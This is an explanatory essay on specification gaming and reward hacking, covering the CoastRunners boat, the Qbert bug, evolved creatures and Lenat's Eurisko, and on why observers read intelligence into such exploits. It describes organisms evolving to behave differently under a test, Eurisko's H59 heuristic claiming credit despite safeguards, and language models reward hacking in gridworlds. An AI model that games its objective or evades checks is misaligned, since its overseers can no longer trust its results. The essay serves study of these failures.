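# Why exploits found by optimizers are mistaken for general intelligence

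## What an exploit is, and what people infer from one

Programs that learn by trial and error sometimes reach a high score in ways their makers never intended. In a well-known case from 2016, the AI company OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a motorboat racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the program steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored, on average, 20 percent more than human players, even though the boat caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way on the track.

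People who hear of a case like this tend to infer from the score that the program has insight into the game, an inclination to cheat, or a general cleverness that would work just as well elsewhere. Sometimes they are right. Explaining when requires a few terms, most of which the boat example can illustrate.

### Optimizer, objective, exploit, search budget

An optimizer is a procedure that tries many candidate solutions and keeps or strengthens those that score higher. For CoastRunners, the optimizer was reinforcement learning, which trains a program by giving it a numerical reward for its actions and shifting it towards the actions that earned more. The objective is the score the optimizer is set to raise, which may differ from what its makers wanted. OpenAI's researchers wanted a boat that finishes races. They assumed that a boat earning more points would be better at this, so they included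 the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

An exploit is a way to get a high score by using a flaw in the task, the simulator or the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. When a trained AI system finds and uses exploits, researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming.

The search budget is the number of attempts an optimizer made before producing the behaviour that observers see. OpenAI's post doesn't give this number for the boat, and its video shows the finished circuit of the lagoon but none of the failed attempts before it.

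*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) later rebuilt the boat race on a tiny grid with four arrow tiles on a ring-shaped track. A boat earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction and loses 1 point with every step. A boat that laps the track enters an arrow tile on every second step, and so does a boat that moves on and off a single tile. Over 100 steps, each collects 50 × 3 − 100 = 50 points, though the second boat makes no progress around the track. Leike and colleagues trained small neural networks on this and similar puzzles, giving each run 1 million steps of practice and repeating the run from 20 random starting points. A person can take in the track at a glance, but with episodes of at most 100 steps, each run gave the network at least 10,000 attempts.

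The choice of objective largely determines which behaviour a policy (the learned rule that picks the next move) ends up with. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes ten policies trained on the same grid. They were rewarded for real progress around the track instead of arrow points, and they were well behaved. The paper reports that a policy trained on the arrow points alone "discovers the exploit by itself". Rewarding the wrong thing was enough to produce the exploit, without anyone adding cunning to the policy.

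An optimizer is also easy to confuse with what it produces. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally for options that score high on an objective it represents. Training algorithms and planning programs qualify. A bottle cap doesn't, because the search for a shape that would keep water in the bottle was done by a human designer and not by the cap. The boat's policy came out of a search for points, but whether the policy itself pursued points depends on its internal workings, and Hubinger and colleagues argue that behaviour alone cannot settle this.

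People call a result an exploit when it doesn't fit what the system's makers wanted, regardless of how it came about. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead. They place this on the same spectrum as Move 37, which startled Go experts when the program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol, and they concede that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. Both came from an optimizer raising a score. Since a crude search can find an exploit as well as a very capable system can, we can infer little about an optimizer's ability from the fact that it found one.

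### Three conclusions that travel together

Someone who watches the boat may conclude any of the following:

- The system knows what it is doing here. It has grasped that the targets come back and that the lagoon pays better than the race.
- The system intends to break the rules.
- The system would do as well on other tasks.

Ordinary descriptions blur these together. The journalist James Meigs, in *When Artificial Intelligence Goes Nuts*, wrote that the game does not require crossing the finish line, so the program "didn't bother with that nicety", and credited it with an "out-of-the-box strategy". Experts write this way too. Jack Clark co-wrote OpenAI's post, and nine years later, in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalled a boat that "was willing to keep setting itself on fire" for its goal and said it was no different from a language model trained to be helpful.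 Even the original post warned of goals that AI agents might "misinterpret", which suggests that the program had been told about the race and misunderstood.

Not every such phrase expresses a theory of machine minds. Clark was arguing that objectives are hard to specify, a problem the boat and the language model share. But a reader who knows nothing about the training can judge only by the wording, and "willing" suggests much more than "trained on points".

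Whether the system knows what it is doing depends on what its behaviour responds to. A perturbation test checks this by changing the task slightly, for example by moving the three targets or changing the delay before they reappear. A program that had picked up the pattern should adjust, while one that had only learned a high-scoring series of turns should keep making them in the wrong place. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* that researchers can also examine the network's internal activity, checking what information it encodes and then whether altering that information changes what the network does. They consider the last kind of evidence the strongest, but it is scarce. A clip of one boat in one lagoon shows behaviour under a single condition, which is among the weakest evidence of understanding.

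To break a rule intentionally, a system needs some representation of the rule. In CoastRunners, the researchers wanted the boat to finish the race, but nothing in the reward conveyed this. Leike and colleagues raise the same difficulty about their grid, asking how the program is supposed to know that stepping back and forth is not just as valid as driving around the track. Evidence of intent would have to show that the system had information about what its makers wanted and acted against their wishes. Such evidence is at least conceivable for language models, which can read instructions and write out their reasoning, and arguments about their reward hacking often depend on it.

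A model's behavior can be misleading even when its written reasoning is available. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models text versions of the DeepMind grids without telling them the goal. One task measures whether a program will accept an off-switch. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored near the maximum, as an obedient model would, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch-off tile for an object to collect.

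Of the three conclusions, only the one about other tasks concerns general intelligence, the ability to reach goals across many different and unfamiliar tasks. The working definition in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) explicitly excludes narrow specialists and programs that optimize within a single domain. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes five levels of generality. A system reaches level two by mastering a family of closely related tasks, such as board games, and level five by handling every cognitive task that humans can. Judging by its behavior in the lagoon, the boat's program does not reach level two. Even if it understood CoastRunners perfectly, or broke the game's rules deliberately, it could still have been unable to play any other game.

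Showing that a system has broad ability takes results from a fair number of other tasks. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that evaluators cannot observe most capabilities directly and have to infer them from varied performance data. An exploit is one data point, and it may not even be a sign of high ability. When Çağatan and Zhao ran their language models on the grid boat race, GPT-5-mini fell into the two-cell loop, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove proper laps. GPT-5-mini did worse on the designers' hidden measure, as one would expect, but it also earned less of the visible reward, averaging 9.4 points against 24.1. In the run that Çağatan and Zhao illustrate, it settled into the loop only after step 36 of 50. The weaker player was the one that used the exploit here, though one small puzzle and two models cannot establish a rule.

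### Performance and competence

People who read too much into one result confuse performance with competence, an older distinction from psychology and philosophy. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how well behaviour meets the standard for a task, and competence as the underlying capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. In their example, one student passes a test by copying from a neighbour without knowing the material, while another knows the material but panics and fails, so a teacher who sees only the marks would misjudge both.

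An exploit resembles the copied test. OpenAI's program scored well without being competent at racing, though it was plainly competent at collecting points in that lagoon. Much confusion comes from not saying which task a program is good at. *Just aware enough* (2026) includes an account by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, who say that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task, under suitable conditions, when it "tries". The success must also be no coincidence, a condition meant to keep memorised answers and gamed tests from passing as ability. The boat's high score would meet that condition for collecting points but not for racing.

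The roboticist Rodney Brooks has warned about this mistake for over a decade, including in the title of his 2015 essay, *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*. He later wrote that when people hear a machine has performed some task, they infer a broader competence, and that their resulting estimate is usually "wildly overinflated". This is an experienced engineer's opinion, not a measurement, but it describes the step from "it found a trick in this game" to "it is clever".

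### Crediting too much and crediting too little

Agency attribution is an observer's judgement that something has goals, beliefs or intentions, as in "The boat was after points." It isn't always a mistake. Most people attribute goals to a dog digging under a fence, and this lets them predict the dog rather well. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting things the intentional stance. Anthropomorphism goes further and gives human characteristics to something that is not human, as in "The boat couldn't be bothered to finish." Similarly, the dog wants to get out, but someone who says it is digging to spite its owner is probably anthropomorphizing. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) connects this ancient habit with Francis Bacon's "Idol of the Tribe", the false belief that human sense is the measure of things.

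People also make the opposite error, missing or dismissing an ability because it doesn't take a human form. Millière and Rathkopf call this anthropocentric bias, and the primatologist Frans de Waal calls it anthropodenial. One form is to take any failure as proof of incapacity. Millière and Rathkopf cite a comparison in which people seemed to beat language models at complicated nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions and training. Once a researcher gave the models a few examples, they did as well as the people or better. Another form is to deny an ability because the method is unfamiliar, for example by claiming that a program that adds correctly by a general procedure can't really add unless it does so the way people do. Humans also fail in odd, predictable ways. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that psychologists have catalogued human cognitive biases since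 the 1970s, and argues that isolated failures of that sort in a language model do not by themselves show that it cannot think.

People can underestimate the program from the boat's behavior as easily as they can overestimate it. A viewer who sees the boat burning and going in circles could wrongly conclude that the program is simply stupid, even though it beat human players at the only task it was given. The circling also doesn't show that such programs can't learn to race, because the same training method produced proper laps on the grid version once the reward was for progress.

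Case reports can establish that exploits happen and what people said about them, though they seldom give the search budget. Theory and experiments with human observers can explain why an exploit is easily mistaken for intelligence, and studies of wording can show how much the way it is described adds to that impression. Finding out whether observers were right about a particular system requires testing that system on altered tasks, on other tasks, or with the exploit removed.

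## Case reports: exploits that optimizers found and what people said about them

One of the best-known exploits, in the 1980s video game Qbert (officially Q\*bert), was reported in enough detail to estimate the search budget used to find it. The player hops a character around a pyramid of cubes, which change colour when the character lands on them, and has to change them all without being caught by an enemy. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used Qbert and seven other Atari games to test whether a very simple optimizer from the 1970s could compete with a newer, more specialised one.

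### The search behind the Qbert bug

The optimizer is an evolution strategy. It works on a neural network with about 1.7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine the network's behaviour. The network receives the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and picks a joystick movement. Starting from random parameters, the optimizer repeats this cycle:

1. It makes 798 variants of the current network by adding random noise to the parameters.
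2. It has each variant play one game and records the score.
3. It ranks the variants by score and discards all but the best 50.
4. It averages the parameters of those 50 to get the network for the next cycle.

The average weights the variant in place *i* in proportion to log(50.5) − log(*i*), so the winner contributes about 8 percent and the variant in fiftieth place about 0.02 percent. Only the ranking matters, so a variant that wins by a million points counts no more than one that wins by ten. No step in the cycle analyses the game or works out why a variant did well.

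For each game, Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran the training three times, each on 400 processors for 10 hours. They estimate that a run had time for up to thousands of cycles. Even one thousand would be 798,000 games of Qbert. They then tested each finished network on 30 games, and the three Qbert networks averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points. At a checkpoint within the first two hours of training, none of the three had averaged more than 8,000.

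Two of the solutions were odd. In one, the character waits at the edge of the pyramid until an enemy is right beside it and then jumps off. The enemy follows and dies. The character loses a life, but the points for the enemy are enough to earn a new one, so the cycle can start again. In the other, the character finishes the first level and then hops about, apparently at random. For reasons Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know, the game does not move on to the second level, the platforms blink, and the score climbs to almost a million before time runs out.

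The network that found this bug could not trigger it reliably. It scored low in 22 of its 30 test games, so its average of 263,242 has a standard deviation of 433,050. The 30 games add up to about 7.9 million points, and if the eight good ones account for nearly all of them, they averaged a little under a million each. The network's parameters were the same in every game, but the start varied, with the character standing idle for up to 30 steps. The network seems to have learned a way of playing that sometimes runs into the bug, without learning what triggers it.

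The researchers later explained how they thought this had happened, in remarks to The Register that appear in Alphr's *AI learns to cheat at Q\*bert*. The network first had to learn to almost finish the first level, through "many small improvements". They suspected that one variant then triggered the bug by chance and scored far better than the other variants. It got the largest weight in that cycle's average, which moved the network towards parameters where more variants would trigger the same bug. This account is a reconstruction, but it fits the algorithm, and no step in it involves understanding how the bug works. The finished network also couldn't discover the bug during a game and remember it, because its parameters stay fixed while it plays and it receives only the last four frames.

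The same procedure did much worse in other games. In Pong, the network from one run scored the maximum of 21 in every test game, while the network from another lost by almost 10 points on average. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the network dived to the bottom and shot left and right until it ran out of oxygen. In Alien, it picked up an item that made it invincible and collected points from enemies as they appeared, but it couldn't tell when the invincibility ended. The best Breakout network opened a tunnel through the bricks, as networks trained by reinforcement learning do, but still lost quickly from some starting positions. Each game had its own network, and the Qbert network played only Qbert, so these results are about the optimizer.

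### What reporters and players made of it

The story reached the press within days, and much of the coverage credited the program with knowledge or motives. Alphr wrote that the program exploited the bug "as any score-hunting player would", and did so every time it played. MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games* described "underhanded tricks" and a "carefully planned suicide". CinemaBlend's *An AI Has Discovered A Never Before Found Q-Bert Glitch* wondered whether the program knew that a hidden feature was there, and called the case a look into "the psychology of AI adaptability". Leswing's article was headlined *A computer was trained to play Qbert and immediately broke the game*, which suggests that the computer needed no time to find the exploit.

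Some of this is wrong. "Every time" should be 8 times in 30, and "immediately" leaves out 4,000 processor-hours of training per run. "Planned" is harder to check, but the network turns frames into joystick movements and has no component that looks ahead.

Several reporters did explain the method well. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* attributed the find to "trial and error" and described how the researchers generated many programs, kept the best and changed them slightly. Inverse's *A.I. Uses Evolutionary Algorithm to Find Previously Unknown Video Game Hack* described the same process and reported the 8 successes in 30. TechSpot's *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug* also described it and reported the 22 failures. Leswing quoted the original paper's passage about the failures. But articles that explained the method soberly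 often had loaded wording in or near the headline, so people who read only that far saw the cheating but not the trial and error. Inverse's article ran under the line "Algorithms are cheaters", and MIT Technology Review mentioned underhanded tricks in the line under its headline, just above a short, plain account of the method.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues used this vocabulary before reporters did, writing that the agent "stops showing interest in completing the level" and starts to "bait" an enemy. They were describing what a viewer sees in the video, and they had explained the algorithm to their readers a few pages earlier.

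Most articles also reported that no human had ever found the bug, which makes the program look superhuman. Warren Davis, who designed and programmed the arcade original, wrote on Twitter that "This certainly doesn't look right", but added that he wasn't familiar with the Atari version and doubted that the arcade game would behave this way. Some people who had played the Atari version remembered the bug. In a thread that mckafka99 (2018) opened on the AtariAge forum, a player called FujiSkunk recalled triggering it often enough to recognise it, usually by tugging the joystick while the end-of-level bonus was counting down. FujiSkunk always died before being able to exploit it and never noticed the extra points. In another thread, which LS650 (2018) started, a second player remembered seeing the blinking platforms once on a real console. The video could have influenced these memories, but within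 weeks a third player, gsampson35, had copied the program's moves and reported filming the glitch on a console at home. People had apparently stumbled on the bug before the program did, but had no procedure for learning to repeat it reliably.

After watching the video, a player on the forum called jaybird3rd guessed that the program had found the exploit by accident and not through "some sophisticated analysis". This agrees with what the researchers said. Another player, Atariboy, refused to believe that the program was "so smart" and blamed faulty emulation of the console. That was too sceptical, since gsampson35 later got the bug to work on real hardware.

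In 2020 a player called ChildOfCv proposed a cause but had not tested it. When the level ends with the character in the bottom row and the enemy just above, the enemy may move into a row that doesn't exist. The game would then keep writing the enemy's horizontal position over the timer that is supposed to end the level, so the timer would never reach zero. If this is right, the trick depends on two neighbouring locations in the console's memory, and the network had no information about either because it received only pixels.

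### Falling towers, fake sleepers and a robot on its elbows

Researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures had swapped stories like this for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of them, including the Qbert one, as first-hand accounts. The optimizers differ in detail, but all of them copy candidate solutions with random changes and make more copies of the better ones.

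In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks to move the joints. He wanted them to walk or crawl, and scored each creature on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Evolution instead produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some of which somersaulted to get further. A tall body starts with a lot of potential energy, which becomes speed as it falls, without any coordinated movement. Sims prevented this by letting the creatures settle before scoring began.

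Peter Krcah twice tried to evolve creatures that jump, and both times the search found an easier way than jumping to raise the score. Krcah first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some scored well by being tall towers that never moved. Krcah then measured how far the block that had started lowest got from the ground. Scores rose almost tenfold for some creatures with a heavy "head" on top of a long thin pole, which kicked off and toppled head first, swinging the foot of the pole high into the air. Lehman and colleagues call this "another cheat" that evolution had discovered.

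A story from Charles Ofria sounds more like deceit. Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for space, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. After each mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to climb. The test always used the same inputs, and organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Lehman and colleagues write that these organisms were "in effect" playing dead. After Ofria randomised the inputs, organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that made them copy faster, so some of them passed the test. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along whole family lines.

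The test itself produced the behavior that a reader might credit to the organisms. Ofria's system deleted every mutant that copied fast under test, leaving only those that were slow under test. Of these, the ones that copied fast elsewhere left the most offspring. The organisms did respond differently to the test inputs, so Lehman and colleagues' word "recognize" is fair in a limited sense, but no organism needed to represent the test as a test or Ofria as someone to fool.

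The six-legged robot differs from the other cases because what it did was legitimate. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a robot that could keep walking after an injury, so they used a simulator to build a large stock of gaits in advance. Their optimizer, MAP-Elites, divides the possible gaits into cells according to the share of time each of the six feet touches the ground, and looks for the fastest gait in every cell. One cell required all six feet to touch the ground 0 percent of the time. The team assumed this cell would stay empty, but MAP-Elites filled it. The video showed the robot flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. Any foot contact before the flip didn't count, because the scoring ignored the first few tenths of a second.

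The gait is clever, and a human engineer who proposed it would deserve some credit for asking whether a robot could walk without using its feet, as well as for finding a way to do it. Cully and colleagues had supplied that question to MAP-Elites by defining a cell for such walking, even if they didn't expect anything to fill it, and the optimizer searched that cell as it searched all the others.

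Lehman and colleagues argue that we should call such results creative. They use what they describe as the standard definition of creativity, which requires a thing to be both original and effective. Natural evolution meets it, having produced several kinds of wing and many ways of drawing energy from the environment, and they think it would be "parochial" not to call evolution creative when we would say so of a human who invented the same things. They see no reason to treat evolution in a computer differently, though they concede that evolution lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity.

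This is a reasonable use of the word, but the definition applies only to the product. A toppling tower can be original and effective (at raising the score) whatever process led to it, so calling it creative is not evidence that the process understood anything or could do something else. Many readers will take "creative" to imply understanding or wider ability, and Lehman and colleagues encourage them a little by writing about evolution's "creative mischief" and comparing it to lawyers who find loopholes.

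They are more careful about surprise, which they define as a difference between the outcome and what the experimenter expected, and so as a fact about the experimenter. They also warn that a reader who already knows the answer will underrate how hard it was to foresee. Both points are fair, but a result can astonish a good engineer and still be easy for a search to find. For instance, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and many of the robots got there by spinning in eccentric loops. Analysis showed that the spinning solutions took up an extremely large part of the space of possible controllers, while the textbook solution needed a delicate balance and took up very little. A random search was therefore most likely to find the strange behaviour.

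### AM and Eurisko

Experts, as well as newspaper readers, can make too much of such results. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat built two programs that impressed and divided experts. The first, AM (1976), explored elementary mathematics. It started with concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for modifying concepts, testing them and rating how interesting they were, and it rediscovered arithmetic. Haase (1987) recalled in *Discovery Systems* that AM used surprisingly simple methods and made "the dream of super-intelligent machines" look close, but no automated super-mathematicians followed.

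Lenat's second program, Eurisko, was supposed to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts. It gave each heuristic a "Worth" of up to 1,000, based on how useful it had been. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how H59, one of the first heuristics the program made, quickly climbed to 999. Lenat's group examined it "quite excitedly" and at first could not see what was so good about it. Then they found that whenever the program made a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. The group eventually had to set aside a small core of code that the rest of the program couldn't alter.

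A second accident from the same experiments suggests that H59 was not a fraud. Eurisko produced a heuristic that said all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. Because that heuristic was itself machine-made, it was one of the first to be eliminated. A program that schemed for credit would be unlikely to produce a rule that eliminated itself. Both heuristics came from a process that altered rules and recorded how they performed, without checking whether they made sense.

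Eurisko's greatest public success was in the Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, a war game in which players spend an imaginary trillion credits on a space fleet under more than a hundred pages of rules. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, carrying many small missiles. It also had one tiny, fast ship that almost nothing could hit. If a battle went badly, this ship could stay in the fight alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and the battle would then start over. Eurisko won the 1981 national tournament with this fleet. The organisers then changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet.

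Eurisko spent 1,300 hours of computer time on the design, mostly simulating battles and analyzing them. About every 12 hours, Lenat reviewed the results, removed heuristics that looked bad and rewarded those that looked good. He later credited the win about 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to Eurisko. The idea for the tiny ship came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat happened to be the only survivor on its side and couldn't be hit. Lenat wrote that the program had found "unrealistic loopholes" in the rules and no basic principles of fleet design. For example, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

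Still, Eurisko was more than a one-trick program. Most of its specific designs were useless or illegal under the 1982 rules, but its heuristic that the best choice is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme still applied and quickly led to a ship with practically no defence that filled a key role in the new fleet. That is some transfer, though only from one version of a game to the next and with Lenat involved. Eurisko also worked with a human expert to come up with a compact new component for three-dimensional computer chips, but it found no powerful new heuristics in set theory or number theory.

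Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, compared Lenat's published descriptions of AM with the details of the program and found that the two didn't match well. The descriptions presented a simple, uniform scheme, but the program seemed to rely on more special-purpose code, so readers could not tell how much of its success came from the general heuristics. This criticism of the reporting applies to any exploit that people know only from a summary.

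Lenat had meanwhile reached a different explanation in the 1983 paper. AM stored each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp, which tested whether something was an example of the concept. It invented new concepts by altering this code. For example, the test for "set of sets" checks that a thing is a set and that all of its members are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gave a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. This kept working because Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so many useful mathematical concepts take only a line or two of code, and a small random change to one often produces another. Lenat wrote that this made AM's success look "much more like a fluke". As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the same kinds of changes produced useful concepts less and less often. Even the rediscovery of arithmetic meant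 little, since AM had started with multisets (collections that may contain the same thing twice), which are the natural way to represent what one adds and multiplies.

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown still described AM's heuristics as the source of its power, and attributed its limits to its inability to find new ones for the fields it opened up. But they also asked where the meaning of AM's concepts lay, an unusual question for the maker of a celebrated program. AM manipulated code, and people interpreted the results as prime numbers.

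AM may have achieved something even if the critique and the reassessment are right. The computer scientist Dietterich called it a "success" because it displayed interesting and novel behaviour, and a "methodological failure" because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. Lenat's account of the Lisp connection is plausible, but it too came from reflection on past runs. One could have tested it by running AM with the same heuristics in a language less suited to mathematics.

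### What gets told, and how it changes

All these stories reached the public because someone found them worth telling. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. People don't submit reports of searches that found nothing odd, and journals prefer the final experiment that worked to the earlier ones that went wrong. The collection therefore shows that many optimizers find exploits, in many kinds of task, but it can't show how often. It is also a poor guide to which systems find them, because it leaves out the capable systems that did what their makers wanted. Chrabaszcz and colleagues give some idea of frequency, though from a small sample. They trained their simple optimizer 24 times on eight games and report a software bug of this kind in only one game.

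Stories also change as people pass them on. Lehman and colleagues set out to replace an oral tradition that was "prone to error" with fact-checked, first-hand accounts, and Chrabaszcz and Hutter are among their co-authors. Even so, their account of the Qbert exploit differs from the original. It omits the 22 low scores. Davis had said only that the Atari version was unfamiliar and looked wrong, but they use this as evidence that even the original developers didn't know of the bug after decades of play, although they mention in parentheses that the developers' version was different. In their account, the character also no longer loses a life when it jumps off the pyramid. That change may be a correction, because FujiSkunk described the same trick on the forum and said that the death doesn't count. The other two changes make the program look more impressive than it was.

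The most famous story of this kind may never have happened. As people usually tell it, the US military trained a neural network to pick out photographs with camouflaged tanks in them. It worked perfectly in the laboratory but failed in the field. All the photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and all those without came from sunny ones, so the network had learned to detect the weather. In some versions the tanks appear on sunny days instead, and in others the network has to tell American tanks from Soviet ones and relies on picture quality. The writer Gwern Branwen, who has collected many versions, could not trace the story to any documented experiment. Unlike the Qbert headlines, it makes the machine look more foolish than people had thought, so retold stories don't always make a program look smarter. Networks do learn accidental cues like these, but the tank story can't count as an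 example until someone finds a documented experiment behind it.

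## Theory: why the result of blind search looks like insight

The finished Qbert network and a clever human player could produce the same recording of a character hopping around on blinking platforms while the score climbs. Long before anyone trained programs on video games, several writers asked how much people can learn from behavior about what produced it. Most of them thought observers read too much into it, though for different reasons.

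### Simple mechanisms and complicated paths

Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, opens *The Psychology of Thinking* with an ant walking home across a beach. It climbs a small dune at an angle and goes around a pebble. Simon sketches the path and shows the unlabelled drawing to a friend, who could take it for the track of an expert skier on a rocky slope, a boat tacking upwind between islands, or even a student's search for a proof in geometry. Simon attributes the path's complexity to the beach. The ant knows roughly where home is but can't see far, so it deals with each obstacle as it comes. A machine of the same size with a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle, might leave much the same track.

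Simon called this an empirical hypothesis, which one can test by checking whether simple rules would reproduce the ant's behavior on this beach or a similar one. With some hedging, he then made the same claim about people, counting a person's memories as part of the environment. He therefore wasn't distinguishing humans from machines.

Much of what looks clever about the boat's circuit in CoastRunners likewise comes from the lagoon, where the game's makers put three targets that kept reappearing. But the boat's turns came from training, whereas the ant works out its detours as it walks, using rules it already has. The boat's path therefore also reflects earlier attempts, which the video doesn't show.

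*Vehicles* (1984), by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, is a series of thought experiments about building toy vehicles. Suppose a vehicle has two light sensors, each driving the motor on the opposite side. A light on the left then speeds up the right wheel, so the vehicle turns towards the light and goes faster as it gets closer. Someone watching might say it is attacking the lamp. In *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, a review of the book, Shalizi lists fear, aggression and love among the things such wiring can produce, and allows readers to put scare quotes around the words.

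Braitenberg called the lesson the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a page about a simulator for these machines, explains that guessing a structure from its behaviour is much harder than creating one that behaves that way. In a passage from his book quoted in Swarthmore College's *Lab 4* (2007), Braitenberg says this is because many different mechanisms behave identically, so nobody can determine the hidden one exactly without opening the box. He adds that "when we analyze a mechanism we tend to over estimate its complexity".

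This last claim doesn't follow from the rest. If many mechanisms fit the behaviour, an observer could just as well guess one that is too simple. Braitenberg offered the claim as a point about psychology, and the Swarthmore exercise treats it as a hypothesis. Students run the same light-seeking program on three robots, two of which carry lamps on their backs. They ask three people to watch for at least five minutes, and record whether the viewers use words like "wants" or imagine more elaborate controls than the robots have. The bias plausibly arises because viewers describe behaviour by its apparent purposes, such as following a friend or getting out of the way, and then imagine some machinery for each purpose, although the builder may have needed only two wires.

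Builders normally know what they built. Braitenberg wrote that his simple vehicles contain nothing "that we have not put there ourselves". Later in the book, someone copies vehicles sloppily, and those that destroy themselves or leave the lab drop out. A person who makes machines this way does not know why the surviving ones work. Optimizers put engineers in the same position. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote every line of their algorithm and still could not say why Qbert's platforms blinked. Like everyone else, they had to study the result from outside, though they knew how long the search had taken.

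### Predicting with beliefs and desires

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what something will do:

- The physical stance relies on what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. A cook uses it to predict what happens to a pot left on the burner.
- The design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it.
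- The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants.

The intentional stance works on people almost all the time. It also works on a chess computer, which won't take your knight because it "knows" that it would then lose a rook. Dennett even recalls an electrician who protected a water pump by reasoning that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground.

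Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute to a system all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. This is sensible with people, since we assume that someone who watched a gun being loaded knows it is loaded. But the rule can easily go wrong when applied to the product of an optimizer. Some variants in the run that produced the Qbert network probably triggered the bug and scored enormously, so by this rule the network should know about the bug. Those games did affect its parameters, but parameters can make certain moves more likely without containing any information about why those moves score well.

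According to Dennett, a system really has beliefs if its behaviour is "reliably and voluminously" predictable from the intentional stance. Stories about exploits rarely meet this standard, because the storyteller sees the behaviour first and then supplies a belief and a desire to explain it. A real prediction would be that the boat will go after the targets when someone moves them across the lagoon. *grokking the intentional stance*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that predictions for unfamiliar situations need further assumptions about how the system works inside. We make such assumptions about other people without noticing, and they usually hold because other people are built like us.

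Datteri (2026) also argues, in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, that attributing a mind to a system is separate from attributing rationality to it. People may think that a robot has beliefs and desires and still expect it to act irrationally. Dennett ties the two together, but when he raised the question of what rationality is, he left it unanswered. People can also treat a system as rational without attributing a mind to it. Datteri's example is the psychologist John Anderson's method of rational analysis, in which a researcher specifies a goal, models the environment, makes minimal assumptions about the system's limits and calculates the best behaviour, without attributing desires to the system.

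Anyone who knows the scoring rule and the positions of the targets could predict that a well-optimized boat will circle in the lagoon, regardless of how its program works. "The boat is after points" is harmless as shorthand for that prediction, but a listener who takes it to mean that the boat knows about the points is mistaken.

### Good reasons that nobody had in mind

Dennett later explained how something can be well designed without anyone having understood the design. The title of *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009) comes from a critic called MacKenzie, who complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, one can make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks this is an accurate summary of the theory and no objection to it. He sees the same inversion in Alan Turing's work on computation. Before Turing, "computers" were people, many of them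 with degrees in mathematics. Turing showed that a machine could do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett calls both cases competence without comprehension.

A cuckoo chick pushes its host's eggs out of the nest and so gets more food. The extra food is a good reason to push them out, but the chick doesn't need to know that. Natural selection didn't represent the reason either, since chicks that pushed ate better and tended to leave more descendants. Dennett calls reasons like this "free-floating rationales". He also compares the food sieve of a caddis fly larva with a lobster trap. The two have similar features for similar reasons, but only the trap makers thought about those reasons, and even they may have arrived at some features by blind trial and error.

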